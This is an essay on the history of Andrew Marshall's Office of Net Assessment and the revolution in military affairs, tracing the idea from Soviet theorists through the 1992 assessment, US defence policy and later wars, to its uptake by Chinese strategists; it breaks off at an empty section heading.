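# Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment and the revolution in military affairs

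## The office, its method and its reading of Soviet military theory, 1973–1990

The Office of Net Assessment (ONA) is a small office in the US Department of Defense that compares the long-term military strength of the United States with that of its rivals. Andrew Marshall directed it from its founding in 1973 until January 2015. Outside the Pentagon, he is mainly associated with the "revolution in military affairs", a large change in warfare that comes from combining new technology with new organisations and new operational concepts (plans for how forces will fight with given weapons and organisation). Much of that idea came from Soviet officers, who argued during the 1970s and 1980s that sensors, computers and precise long-range weapons were about to transform war. Marshall's staff read what they wrote.

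### Marshall and the founding of the office

Marshall earned a master's degree in economics at the University of Chicago and in 1949 joined the RAND Corporation, a California research institute where civilian analysts developed much of early American nuclear strategy. He stayed for more than twenty years, then joined Henry Kissinger's staff at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Schutte (2015) argues in *Casting Net Assessment* that by then Marshall had formed most of his ideas about net assessment and about how large organisations behave.

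The office took about two years to set up. According to *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010), a Pentagon directive created the post of director in December 1971. The White House was also interested, and on 29 March 1973 President Nixon ordered work on a programme of national net assessments in *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (National Security Council, 1973). In a memo of the same date, *Program for National Net Assessment*, Marshall (1973) advised against negotiating a definitive list of topics with other departments, because that would close off Kissinger's options. Nixon later approved the programme in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224* (National Security Council), with a standing committee from the State Department, the Pentagon and the office of the Director of Central Intelligence. James Schlesinger, who had known Marshall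 at RAND, became secretary of defence in 1973 and oversaw the creation of the Pentagon office. Marshall became its director on 18 October.

Marshall reported directly to the secretary and deputy secretary of defence. This gave his staff of "a dozen or so people" unusual access to the department's leaders, but it also made their influence depend on the secretary's interest. Skypek (2007), in *The Office of Net Assessment and U.S. Defense Policy*, found that the office had the most influence under Harold Brown and Donald Rumsfeld and the least under Caspar Weinberger and William Cohen. In 1999 it still had only twelve staff, in what The Nation's *The Man From ONA* described as a small office on the Pentagon's third floor. Many of its assessments remain secret. Marshall avoided publicity, and Schutte repeats one writer's remark that many people in the Pentagon first saw his face in a 1994 newspaper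 sketch.

### How a net assessment works

Marshall complained that ordinary military analysis stopped at counting men and equipment. At RAND in 1966, he had cited the example of May 1940, when German forces routed French and British armies that looked like their equals on paper. The Germans had worked out a better way to use what they had. Net assessment is meant to include that sort of difference in the comparison before a war begins.

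Skypek reconstructed the office's method from declassified papers and interviews. An analyst first chooses a competition, either in a region, such as Central Europe, or in a type of warfare, such as nuclear forces or war at sea. In The American Interest's *The Exit Interview* (2015), Marshall explained that nobody could assess the whole US–Soviet rivalry at once. The analyst then follows what each side has bought, how much it has spent and what it has trained for over many years. Marshall's rule was to look back twenty years to project five to ten years ahead.

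After the trends, the analyst studies doctrine, meaning how each side intends to fight. In Central Europe, Soviet planners meant to attack in successive waves, or echelons, and to keep the later waves well to the rear so that a nuclear strike could not catch the whole force at once. A count of tanks near the border does not show this plan or the asymmetry it creates. The plan works only if the rear echelons arrive on time, so a defender who can hit them on the road gains far more than the tank totals suggest. Finally, the analyst builds scenarios and plays them out as war games, with separate teams for the two sides, partly to guard against assuming that the opponent thinks as Americans do.

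A net assessment is a diagnosis of problems and opportunities, and the secretary of defense decides on the remedy. It is not a forecast either. *Andy Marshall's Century*, a tribute published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, explains that Marshall turned to scenarios and the study of organisations, which tend to go on doing what they already do, because predictions had a poor record.

An obvious weakness of the method is that the analyst chooses the questions and measures without a textbook, and outsiders can seldom check the work. In a 1974 memorandum, since declassified (Department of Defense, 1974), Marshall told the compiler of a naval assessment that its message was essentially correct but its measures and comparisons were "still rather crude", and that a moderately sophisticated critic could partly discredit them.

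### The dispute over the Soviet defence burden

One of the office's early disputes was about the Soviet "defence burden", which is military spending divided by gross national product (GNP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. Marshall cared about the burden because it affected how long the Soviet Union could keep up its forces. If it was straining to do so, the United States could plan a long competition differently.

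In the mid-1970s the CIA estimated that defence took 6–8% of Soviet GNP. Its analysts listed the ships, tanks and men they could observe, estimated what these would cost in the United States, and converted many of the dollar figures into roubles at a rate that reflected the presumed efficiency of Soviet arms factories. Marshall criticised both the list and the conversion in a letter and paper sent to a staff member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee in September 1975 (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1975). The list was too short, since a recent intelligence review had found some 600,000 military personnel whom earlier estimates had left out. Forces in the Soviet Far East also cost at least half as much again as similar forces elsewhere. In its conversion, the CIA had assumed that Soviet arms plants were remarkably efficient, which made every item look cheap in roubles. When its analysts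 came across Soviet planning figures for shipbuilding, they found that a warship's basic structure cost more than double their rouble estimate. Marshall thought the defence burden was more likely 10–20% of GNP.

The Soviet military burden is military spending divided by economic output, so the estimate of output matters just as much as the estimate of spending. If American output is 100 and Soviet output is 55, the proportion in an Air & Space Forces Magazine article from around 1980, Soviet military spending of 8.25 is a burden of 15%. If the Soviet economy is really a quarter smaller, at 41.25, the same spending is a burden of 20%. This example leaves out prices. Marshall insisted that both spending and output be measured in Soviet prices, which officials set and which often understated what military goods really cost. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later made the size of the economy his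 main charge against the CIA. He wrote in 1990, in a passage Trachtenberg quotes, that Americans had "hugely overestimated both the size of the Soviet economy and its rate of growth".

The CIA revised its estimates of the Soviet military burden in 1976. According to a Business Week article in the CIA's files, the old series showed the burden falling from about 12% in the mid-1950s to roughly 6% in the mid-1970s, while the new estimate was 11–13% for 1970 to 1975. Some critics argued for 14–15%. A higher rouble cost for the same equipment implies a heavier burden on Soviet society and less efficient arms factories, but not a larger army.

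The argument went on for another decade. In February 1982 a correspondent warned Marshall, in a letter that the CIA (1982) later released, that the agency's own data implied a burden of nearly 20% in 1980. A CIA paper with figures for 1983 put it at about 14%, twice the American share, and in 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency agreed on 15–17% for the early 1980s, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported. All these estimates fall within Marshall's 1975 range. He was right that 6–8% was too low, but the top of his range was double the bottom, so later estimates were likely to fall within it. Part of his case also rested on corrections that the CIA was already making. Schlesinger had raised the same suspicion earlier, accusing the intelligence agencies in a 1960 book of "drastically underestimating" the burden, according to the National Institute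 for Public Policy (2024).

Marshall's more original point was that no percentage, however accurate, could settle the matter. A cost to one Soviet official was a benefit to another, so he wanted to know how the leadership perceived the strain and how ministries fought over resources. After the Cold War he sponsored interviews with former Soviet officials. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that the defence industry, not the high command, had played a key role in driving the build-up in numbers, and that American analysts who missed this had exaggerated Soviet aggressive intentions. Marshall was not entirely persuaded, although he had urged others to study the Soviet bureaucracy.

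### Ogarkov and the military-technical revolution

While the economists argued, the office also followed Soviet military journals. Adamski's *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* is the fullest account of their contents. By the early 1970s Soviet theorists had identified two great breaks in twentieth-century warfare, one produced by the mechanisation of armies and air forces between the world wars and the other by nuclear weapons and missiles in the 1950s. From the mid-1970s they announced a third, which they attributed to microelectronics, lasers, automated command systems and precision-guided munitions (bombs, shells and missiles that steer themselves or are steered to a target). They called such a period a military-technical revolution.

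Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977, became its main advocate. He held that the ability to "see and to strike deep" was a break with the past, and that modifying existing forces and plans would not be enough. In May 1984 he wrote in the army newspaper *Red Star* that new non-nuclear weapons would increase the destructive potential of conventional arms at least tenfold and bring their effects closer to those of weapons of mass destruction. If so, a war in Europe might be decided without nuclear weapons. The General Staff drew up its first plan for such a war in 1983.

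The theorists also concluded that a defender with long-range precision weapons could strike the enemy's columns while they were still assembling, instead of waiting for the attack, so the distinction between offence and defence would begin to blur. They assumed that both sides would acquire the new equipment at about the same rate, so superiority would go to whichever side first understood how to use it. Marshall made a very similar argument in Washington in the 1990s.

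### The reconnaissance-strike complex and Assault Breaker

The theory centred on the "reconnaissance-strike complex", which Watts (2013), in *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, describes as a combination of wide-area sensors, precision munitions and an automated command system that joins them. Soviet writers used a separate term, "reconnaissance-fire complex", for the version with short-range weapons (*The Likely Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs*).

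The command system is the least visible part of the complex and the most important. An armoured column moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in fifteen minutes. If a sensor's report takes that long to pass between headquarters, even a perfectly accurate missile lands on an empty road. The complex was meant to cut the time between detection and strike to a few minutes. Soviet writers expected it to work "practically in real time", to reach ten times deeper than the weapons of the Second World War, and to kill a target with a single shot 60 to 90% of the time.

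The Americans were trying to build one. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Assault Breaker, a programme to destroy the Soviet rear echelons before they reached the front. An airborne radar, Pave Mover, would detect moving vehicles far behind the lines, and controllers would pass their location to a missile battery. The missile, either Martin Marietta's T-16 (range 100 kilometres) or Vought's T-22 (120 kilometres), would fly to the area and release smaller guided munitions over the tanks.

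Testing of the components began in 1979. In *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, published by War on the Rocks, Robert Tomes describes a successful demonstration in late 1981 that used the radar, missiles and submunitions together against tanks ninety miles away. That distance, about 145 kilometres, may be too high, since it is further than either missile could fly by Watts's figures. Watts says that tests at the White Sands range in New Mexico had shown the idea to be feasible by December 1982. Both accounts agree that the components worked together, though this was on a small scale and on a test range. The Pentagon never fielded Assault Breaker as such, but the program's radar work led to the JSTARS surveillance aircraft.

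### Why the theory came from Moscow

Marshall later observed that the United States was laying the groundwork for the revolution while Soviet theorists were doing the thinking about it. Adamski largely agrees and gives several reasons. The Soviet armed forces treated military science as a discipline, with official forecasters whose job was to identify changes of era and work out their consequences. They could also draw on the work of Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who had written in the 1930s about striking an enemy through the whole depth of his position, which the new weapons finally seemed to make possible. American and NATO officers saw the same equipment as a way to deal with a narrower problem, the second echelon in Germany. Being behind in electronics may even have helped Soviet writers, because they could study Western systems as evidence about the future without having to make them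 work.

The Soviet military dictionary defined the reconnaissance-strike complex as a "foreign term", and Soviet journals attributed it to the US armed forces, although American specialists treated it as a purely Soviet invention.

Americans had also seen that precision weapons could transform warfare. In February 1975, nine years before Ogarkov's article, a Pentagon planning study argued that conventional munitions with "near zero miss" could replace nuclear weapons in many circumstances. William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief in the late 1970s, spoke of precision strike as having "the potential for revolutionizing warfare". But the Americans seem to have lacked a general theory of how armies should reorganise around it.

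The Soviet Union had the theory but could not carry it out. Ogarkov rehearsed his ideas in large exercises from 1980 and used *Zapad-83* to train troops for a war fought with precision weapons on both sides. But he was on very bad terms with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and lost his post in September 1984. He admitted that there were not enough of the new weapons. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the large budget increases that the General Staff wanted became unthinkable.

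### Did the office deepen Soviet worry?

In his September 2002 foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution*, Marshall wrote that because the Soviets appeared very concerned about these developments, "we concluded that it would be ..." through further American investment in reconnaissance-strike complexes. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the rule that net assessment only diagnoses. Marshall did not say what the worry was supposed to achieve. Given the work on the defence burden, he probably hoped to push a strained rival into costly or unfavourable choices.

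Evidence independent of Marshall and his former staff firmly establishes that Soviet officers were worried about Western weapons. Adamski, working from Soviet publications, found that military intelligence warned in 1978 of a possible technological surprise by NATO, and that professional journals published many more articles on Western deep-strike weapons from that year. The Warsaw Pact's defence ministers considered the conventional weapons of the early 1980s more ominous than the changes that nuclear weapons had brought. From 1984 Soviet forces held very large exercises in strategic defence, which Adamski attributes to the new theory rather than to Gorbachev's later reforms. American programmes added to this anxiety but did not start it, because the Soviet debate began before NATO adopted its deep-strike doctrines.

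The office's own role is much harder to find. Assault Breaker grew out of the 1975 planning study and DARPA's work. Neither Watts, who served two tours in the office, nor Tomes gives Marshall any role in it. The office could have had some influence at the start, when Brown was secretary of defense and listened to it. But Weinberger, who by Skypek's account was among the secretaries who listened least, held the post for most of the 1980s.

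The evidence that this worry changed Soviet decisions on weapons and spending is weaker still. Tomes writes that Ogarkov responded to Assault Breaker by recommending a "strategic pause" in Soviet arms buying, but he cites no source, and Adamski writes that the General Staff asked for a bigger military budget and more control over industry. It got neither. The 1986 report by the CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency dated the slowdown in Soviet military spending to 1974, four years before Assault Breaker began. Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, had suggested that procurement stagnated because Soviet leaders may have seen the external threat "as manageable", which is nearly the opposite of what Marshall's strategy required. And if the defence industry drove procurement, as the former officials said, alarm in the General Staff might have had little effect on it anyway. American precision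 weapons seem to have frightened Soviet planners and changed how they trained, but there is little evidence that the office brought this about or caused Moscow to spend money it would not otherwise have spent.

### The working group on the future security environment

The Soviet writings probably had more effect in Washington. In the mid-1980s the Pentagon official Fred Iklé and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter led the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy. Marshall and the economist Charles Wolf co-chaired its Future Security Environment Working Group, which had to look twenty years ahead and tell military planners which geopolitical and technical changes deserved their attention. The group's report of October 1988 included a paper by Notra Trulock on Soviet views of emerging technology and future war. Much of what Watts later wrote about Soviet expectations, including the kill probabilities,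 comes from that paper.

The group singled out three likely changes. One, by Marshall's account in his foreword to Krepinevich, was that warfare would change greatly within those two decades. Ogarkov had made the same claim. Marshall was not yet sure it was right, and in late 1990 or early 1991 he asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer new to his staff, to work out whether the Soviet theorists had been correct.

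## The 1992 assessment and the campaign for a revolution in military affairs, 1991–2006

### Writing the assessment

Krepinevich began work during the Gulf War. On 24 January 1991, a week into the American-led bombing of the Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait, he and Marshall discussed how they would recognise a new "blitzkrieg" if they saw one. Marshall remarked that such changes usually surprised armed forces. On 1 August, Marshall told a few advisers that he wanted a formal assessment, though he was not sure one was possible. Krepinevich writes that the group thought the question too important to ignore.

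Because the subject was the future, the assessment needed very little classified material. Krepinevich chaired meetings of experts from inside and outside the Pentagon, and Marshall hoped the many panels would also give people a common vocabulary for discussing future war. The panels reached what Marshall described as an apparent consensus that the Russian theorists were right. The office had convened the panels and framed the question, so their agreement is not strong evidence, and they probably did more to interest people in the idea than to test it.

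Instead of intelligence data, Krepinevich used history, especially that of the 1920s and 1930s. Britain and the United States both had aircraft carriers then, with much the same technology. The US Navy expected to fight its way across the Pacific, so it judged a carrier by how many flights it could launch. The Royal Navy valued carriers mainly for finding the enemy and warning its battleships, and the aircraft on board belonged to the Royal Air Force. In the Second World War, American carriers were central to the Pacific campaign, while British carriers played a relatively minor role.

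### What Krepinevich forecast

Krepinevich thought the military-technical revolution then under way might raise military effectiveness tenfold or more, and that it had another ten or twenty years to run. He considered the Gulf War only a glimpse of this revolution, like the 1917 battle of Cambrai, where massed British tanks foreshadowed a kind of warfare that Germany mastered two decades later. The United States had needed nearly six months to link its systems for the Gulf War. Even then, some commanders had more information than they could use, while others worked from rough grids sketched on paper because their maps had not arrived.

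Krepinevich expected future war to be a contest between "hiders" and "finders". If a force that can be seen can also be hit at long range, large, conspicuous equipment becomes a liability. He therefore listed "sunset systems" that would become less central: tanks, manned aircraft, aircraft carriers and other large warships, and large satellites. Small, stealthy, unmanned and closely networked systems would become more important. He did not want to scrap the old equipment, partly because the United States had no rival of comparable strength, and he conceded that some armies would always need tanks. Israel, for example, has no room to retreat on the Golan Heights while it fires from a distance.

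Several of Krepinevich's forecasts concerned American power overseas. Surface ships would become much more vulnerable as satellites and drones became able to track them and aircraft, submarines and land-based missiles became able to strike them. A weaker state would not need to control the sea, because it could place sensors and mines in a strait or along a stretch of coast and cover the area with long-range weapons. Overseas bases would fall within reach of adversaries able to strike first, so American forces would have to begin their attacks from much further away. Both sides would also have a strong motive to shoot early, since whoever first disabled the other's information network might win. Krepinevich feared that this could leave well-equipped rivals in a "hair-trigger" posture.

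He was less successful at identifying the rivals. He put Germany and Japan in the first rank of states, which could compete at once if they chose to, with France and Russia as possible members. He put China in the second rank, which might begin to compete seriously in about ten years, along with India, Israel and perhaps Brazil and Ukraine.

He wrote that the most formidable threat of the next ten to twenty years was arguably a poorer country, which he called a "Streetfighter State". It would have some older advanced weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, but would avoid a direct fight. It would use terrorism and insurgency, put its forces among civilians, and appeal to world opinion. If American troops occupied the country, its fighters would take refuge in remote areas or across a border and try to prolong the conflict and increase casualties.

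The assessment closed with four questions for the Pentagon's leaders: how to identify useful innovations, how to get the armed services to adopt them, how to reform the buying of weapons, and what part allies should play. Krepinevich concluded from history that, for the services to adopt a new idea, senior officers had to protect and promote the younger ones who staked their careers on it. The Pentagon also insisted on specifying a weapon's requirements before anyone knew how forces would use it, so he suggested buying moderate numbers of new systems for experiments.

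Marshall sent Krepinevich's assessment to the secretary of defence in July 1992 and urged him to read at least the four pages containing these questions. Marshall wrote in his covering memo that the Pentagon first had to shrink its Cold War forces without demoralising them, and that experiments could wait two or three years, until budgets had settled.

### The change of name and the 1994 memo

A second, fuller assessment followed in July 1993. Around this time the office dropped "military-technical revolution" in favour of "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), because too many readers took the older phrase to mean a revolution in technology alone. Like the old term, the new one was Soviet in origin. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* credits it to Ogarkov, in 1982.

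Marshall explained his view in two memos. In the first, from August 1993, he argued that, with no large threat in sight, the most important task for the next few years was to search for changes in doctrine, operational concepts and organisation. Lawrence (2025) republished this memo in *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions* and calls it nominally the start of the RMA, though Lawrence himself believes in an "evolution in military affairs".

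In the second memo, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *RMA Update* of 2 May 1994, Marshall noted that officers balked at the word "revolution" for something that might take twenty years or more. He replied that the changes of the 1920s and 1930s had also been slow, and that the character of the change and the size of the improvement were what made it revolutionary. Krepinevich's *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest, gave an older example. Cannon appeared on European battlefields in significant numbers about sixty years after Roger Bacon's gunpowder recipe of 1267, and took almost another century to transform siege warfare.

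Marshall was franker about the weaknesses of the idea than many of its later promoters. Most people agreed that war would change greatly, but nobody had "a vision of the end state". By the early 1920s, J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart in Britain were describing how tanks could restore movement to the battlefield, and Billy Mitchell in America was planning strategic bombing. In 1994 there was "nothing quite like that". Almost all the ideas in circulation came from Russian writings, such as those on the reconnaissance-strike complex. After nearly two years of panels and meetings, the office had added few ideas of its own about what future war would look like.

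Marshall gave several reasons. Senior leaders were occupied with budgets, which were still falling despite his hopes in 1992. Planners had official guidance to prepare for two regional wars in the near future. The most interesting reason was the technology itself. The aeroplane had been a distinctive new machine, around which officers could build a doctrine, a force and a career. Information technology was more like the small electric motors that, once available, "were put in everything and influenced everything". Computers improve radios, bombs and supply depots, but they do not create an obvious new branch of the armed forces with its own champions. Their presence in so many systems also makes it very hard to work out the best design for the whole force. And the people who understood information systems had always played a supporting role to the "warfighters" who ran the services. He thought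 these specialists would have to reach the highest ranks, and would find it harder than aviators had.

In the later part of the memo, which appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall answers a question from William Perry, by then secretary of defence. Perry had asked whether the Pentagon was making a good bet by cutting the size of its forces while protecting readiness and research. In the 1970s it had kept the size of its forces and its research while letting readiness and purchases decline, and that bet had succeeded. Marshall would have cut force size further, and even the readiness of some units if necessary, to pay for work on the long term. He wanted the next ten to twenty years to be a period of experiment, and complained that the Pentagon gave little attention to major competitors who might emerge in twenty or thirty years.

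### Promoting the idea

The office had no authority over the services, so Marshall had to persuade them. He held a three-day roundtable with each service to ask how it was thinking about the future, and had finished three of the four by May 1994. He also paid for historical studies, including Williamson Murray and Allan Millett's *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996). Meanwhile, Perry set up a steering group on the RMA under John Deutch, with five supporting task forces. The office ran the task force on fostering innovation.

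War games were the largest effort. *The Strategic Meeting Engagement* (Blackwell, 2000) lists games that the office held between 1993 and 1998, most of them jointly with the services or other Pentagon bodies, on subjects such as "dominating manoeuvre" for the Army and an "alternative air force". One plan that came out of the games was to fly ground troops from the United States straight into battle against a well-armed Iran in 2025. The troops would not gather at a nearby base first, because Iranian missiles could hit it. Small units would land inside the defended area and attack from many directions in a "swarm". Blackwell proposed testing parts of the plan with real troops in the American West.

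*Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series* (Vickers and Martinage, 2001) describes a separate series of nine major games that the office sponsored between 1995 and 2000. These were set around 2025 to 2030 and used a stronger opponent, a "large peer competitor" modelled on a rising China. In one scenario it invaded Siberia for oil and gas, and in another it intervened in an Indonesian civil war. The players, mostly mid-ranking officers, received a full description of the period's weapons and operational concepts and had to fight with them, which stopped them from falling back on familiar doctrine. The games could not test whether an RMA would happen, because the designers had assumed one. The designers had also assumed that attack would generally beat defence and that stealth would still work.

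Former staff spread the argument outside government. Krepinevich later directed the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, which published the 1992 assessment and helped run the China-like games under contract. The strategist Colin Gray credits Marshall and the office with bringing the RMA into public debate by 1993, and CSBA's *Precision Strike* says that the office "precipitated" the American debate. CSBA is not a neutral source, but Gray's judgement supports its claim.

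In 1995 the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute published a critical study of what it called "a small band" of RMA analysts. It found that they had spent much of their effort defining and describing military revolutions and had produced neither a comprehensive theory nor broad policy choices. Marshall had admitted much of this in his memo the year before. The college had nevertheless held its annual strategy conference in April 1994 with help from Marshall's office.

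### From Joint Vision 2010 to Rumsfeld

The language of the RMA entered official policy in the second half of the 1990s. *Joint Vision 2010*, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 1996, promised that "information superiority" would make American forces faster and more precise in everything from manoeuvre to supply. The Pentagon's four-yearly review of 1997 acknowledged that an RMA was emerging. Neither document required a service to give up its main equipment, and most of the sunset systems on Krepinevich's list kept their funding.

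Donald Rumsfeld went further after he returned as secretary of defence in January 2001. He asked Marshall to lead a study of strategy, which alarmed the services, and in September he published his own four-yearly review. Vickers and Martinage judged its operational challenges "essentially identical" to those in the games with a China-like opponent, including the problem of reaching a distant theatre when the enemy can strike ports and airfields. They were writing for the office and had an interest in finding a match. Still, the review made problems that Marshall had been raising for a decade central to policy.

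In October 2001 Rumsfeld created the Office of Force Transformation under Arthur Cebrowski, a retired vice-admiral. Cebrowski was the leading advocate of "network-centric warfare", in which forces share one electronic picture of the battle so they can act faster than their enemy. "Transformation" largely replaced "RMA" as the usual term, and its use spread abroad. *The Likely Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* notes that NATO set up an Allied Command Transformation in 2003. Rumsfeld's Pentagon closed the office in 2006.

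Marshall presented the revolution in military affairs as a hypothesis. He told the Senate in May 1995 that the change might take twenty to fifty years, and he wanted the services to experiment while the country had no serious rival, in case one appeared. Rumsfeld, by contrast, had a programme and wanted immediate results. He cancelled the Army's Crusader howitzer in 2002, cited the special forces who had called in air strikes from horseback in Afghanistan as an example of transformation, and pressed his generals to invade Iraq with a much smaller force than their existing plan required.

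The two versions did overlap. Marshall had recommended cutting troops to pay for long-term investment, and Krepinevich had written that the clearest near-term aim was to dominate "lesser opponents in limited contingencies". A secretary who wanted a small, fast force could find support in both. But neither man had suggested that such a force could occupy a country cheaply, and Krepinevich had explained in some detail why it might not.

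### The record in war

Precision bombing is the easiest part of the theory to measure. Guided weapons were a small fraction of those used in the Gulf War, though estimates vary with what is counted. The Congressional Research Service's *Precision-Guided Munitions* (2020) gives 6% of all munitions, Krepinevich gives 7% of bombs in *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (Issues in Science and Technology), and Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 9%. The usual figures are about 30% for Kosovo in 1999 and nearly 60% for Afghanistan in 2001–02. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 19,948 guided weapons among the 29,199 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 68%.

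The guided share of American weapons rose between 1991 and 2003 mainly because the Americans needed far fewer unguided bombs. They used roughly 17,000 guided weapons in 1991, not many fewer than in 2003. If those made up 6–9% of the total, the 1991 total was between 190,000 and 280,000. The two campaigns had different aims, but such a large fall in unguided bombing, in a war that overthrew a government, is a real change in how air forces fight.

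The change was slow, much as Marshall had said. American aircraft had dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs in one year of the Vietnam War, and about half hit their targets directly. In 1991 laser-guided bombs were still only 4.3% of the munitions used, although Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes 75% of the damage to them. Only specially equipped aircraft could use them, and they could fail in cloud or smoke. By 2003 the Americans also had thousands of satellite-guided bombs that worked in any weather. Early claims about the new weapons also exceeded the evidence. The Air Force and the manufacturer reported that 80% of the bombs from the F-117 stealth aircraft had hit their targets in the Gulf War, but Congress's auditors, the GAO, later put the figure at 41–60%.

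It is less clear whether the Gulf War helped Marshall's cause. He told the secretary of defence in 1992 that the war had done much to create the consensus behind the assessment. Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist who had worked for Marshall, concluded in 2010 that it did little to shape Marshall's thinking and may have inhibited more innovative thinking in the armed forces. Both can be true, because the war convinced officers that precision weapons worked, but a military that has just won easily has little reason to reorganise, as Krepinevich had worried.

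The aftermath of the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq was much worse for the theory's reputation. The Taliban lost Kabul within weeks in 2001, and Baghdad fell in April 2003 after three weeks of fighting. But by the end of 2006 some 3,000 American troops had died in Iraq, most after the Iraqi army had collapsed and many from homemade roadside bombs. The Taliban had meanwhile returned in strength from refuges in Pakistan. Sensors and guided bombs were of limited use against people who looked like civilians until they attacked.

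Troop numbers also mattered again. The Army's counterinsurgency manual of December 2006 cited a common minimum of 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants. For Iraq, with about 27 million people, that comes to 540,000. The United States had around 140,000 troops there, and the new Iraqi forces meant to fill the gap were often unreliable.

Marshall's defenders can point to the Streetfighter State, a hypothetical opponent with insurgents, human shields and sanctuaries across the border. It was a good forecast of the war in Iraq, though Krepinevich imagined a hostile government directing the resistance, and Iraq's government had fallen. He also excluded a detailed study of the American response to unconventional warfare from the assessment. The war games that followed were mostly about China-like and Iran-like opponents with missiles. The office had seen the danger in 1992 but does not seem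 to have made much effort to prepare anyone for it.

### Biddle, O'Hanlon and the replies

The political scientist Stephen Biddle made the most serious challenge to the idea that technology had transformed battle. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) he asked why the coalition had lost so few soldiers in the Gulf War, fewer than one in 3,000. He used computer simulations of 73 Easting, a battle in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed Republican Guard armour in February 1991. When the simulated Iraqis dug in properly and posted sentries, American losses rose sharply, even with all the Americans' advanced equipment. Biddle concluded that new weapons are very effective against an enemy who makes mistakes but much less so against a competent one. In *Military Power* (2004) he argued that land battles were still largely decided by cover, dispersal and close coordination between infantry,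 armour and artillery, methods that European armies had worked out by 1918. He cited a battle in Afghanistan in March 2002, when American forces watched a small valley intensively before attacking it but found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions before their troops ran into them.

Marshall's side replies that the theory was never about gadgets. Krepinevich had written that new technology alone does not make a revolution, and had warned that decoys, weather and vegetation would frustrate sensors. This is fair, and it is the reason for the change of name, but it answers only half of Biddle's case. Krepinevich also expected long-range fire to become the decisive element in land combat, with tanks reduced to a screening role. That prediction is doubtful if skilled infantry can hide from the best sensors available, because troops would still have to fight them at close range.

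In 2000, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution sorted 29 kinds of military technology by how fast he expected each to improve, and forecast revolutionary progress only in computers. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000–2020* (2018), he found that the forecast had largely held and that ships, vehicles, engines and many sensors had improved at an ordinary pace.

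Marshall's comparison of computers to electric motors is one answer to this. If computers change war by going into everything else, a list that grades ships and engines separately will miss much of their effect. Krepinevich similarly wrote in 1992 that the remaining gains lay less in new systems than in connecting them and reorganising the people who used them. But the claim that a revolution is under way is very hard to refute when the revolution has no distinctive machine, no agreed end state and up to fifty years to run. The more specific forecasts are easier to judge, and O'Hanlon has so far been closer to right about the sunset systems. Decades after the assessment, the United States still relied on carriers, manned fighters and tanks.

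None of the wars up to 2006 tested the forecasts about ships and bases. Precision strike did not spread rapidly to other countries, although CSBA recalls that many observers in the early 1990s expected it to. Iraq, Serbia and the Taliban had no accurate long-range weapons that could threaten an American carrier or a distant airfield, so for fifteen years only one side had the new equipment, whereas Marshall and the Soviet theorists had been thinking about a war in which both sides had it.

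## How Chinese strategists and the Third Offset took up the idea

### Chinese readers in the 1990s

Officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) were studying how to hit back at long range while the United States was fighting opponents who could not. In 1995 their newspaper, *PLA Daily*, began publishing articles on the "military-technical revolution" almost every week, and that October the official media reported a national conference on the subject. Chinese writers also used a version of the American term, *xin junshi geming*, or "new military revolution".

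Wang and Li (1995), two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, gave one of the fuller accounts in *Information Warfare*. In the narrow sense, they wrote, information warfare meant attacking the enemy's command system by bombing headquarters, jamming radios and radars, deceiving enemy intelligence and undermining morale. In the broad sense, it included computer viruses, precision strikes and a contest between the "stealthy" and the "detectors". This contest closely resembles Krepinevich's hiders and finders, but CSBA did not publish his assessment until 2002, so the resemblance probably comes from shared sources. Wang and Li quoted mostly American generals and took their figures from US Army trials, in which digital equipment had raised the hit rate of anti-tank missiles from 55% to 90%. They also believed that smart munitions could hit their targets every time, though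 the Gulf War record was far worse.

The argument was useful to China because it held that a weaker force could take the initiative if it won the contest for information. In 1998 Wang added that China could catch up quickly by absorbing what other countries had invented, because information technology was largely civilian and hard to keep secret. He called this "a chance of a lifetime".

### The "great hero" remark

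General Chen Zhou, the main author of four Chinese defence white papers, told The Economist that the PLA had studied the RMA exhaustively. "Our great hero was Andy Marshall in the Pentagon," he said, and his colleagues had "translated every word he wrote". The magazine quoted him in "The dragon's new teeth", an article on China's armed forces published on 7 April 2012. Marshall's admirers often mention that Chinese officers regarded him as a hero, a remark that comes from this article. RUSI's *Episode 6*, a 2023 podcast from the British defence institute, repeats it without naming a speaker.

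Chen cannot have meant this literally. Marshall published little, many of his office's assessments were secret, and his memos of 1993 and 1994 were internal. Chen may have been thinking of the studies the office commissioned, which Chinese officers read in the 1990s. He was also speaking to a foreign journalist almost two decades after the events.

Major General Wang Pufeng's article "The Challenge of Information Warfare" is better evidence because it dates from the mid-1990s. Wang quoted Marshall and then urged China to build a strategic reconnaissance and warning system, a network joining all the services, and long-range precision weapons, which together make up a reconnaissance-strike complex.

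### Pillsbury's collections

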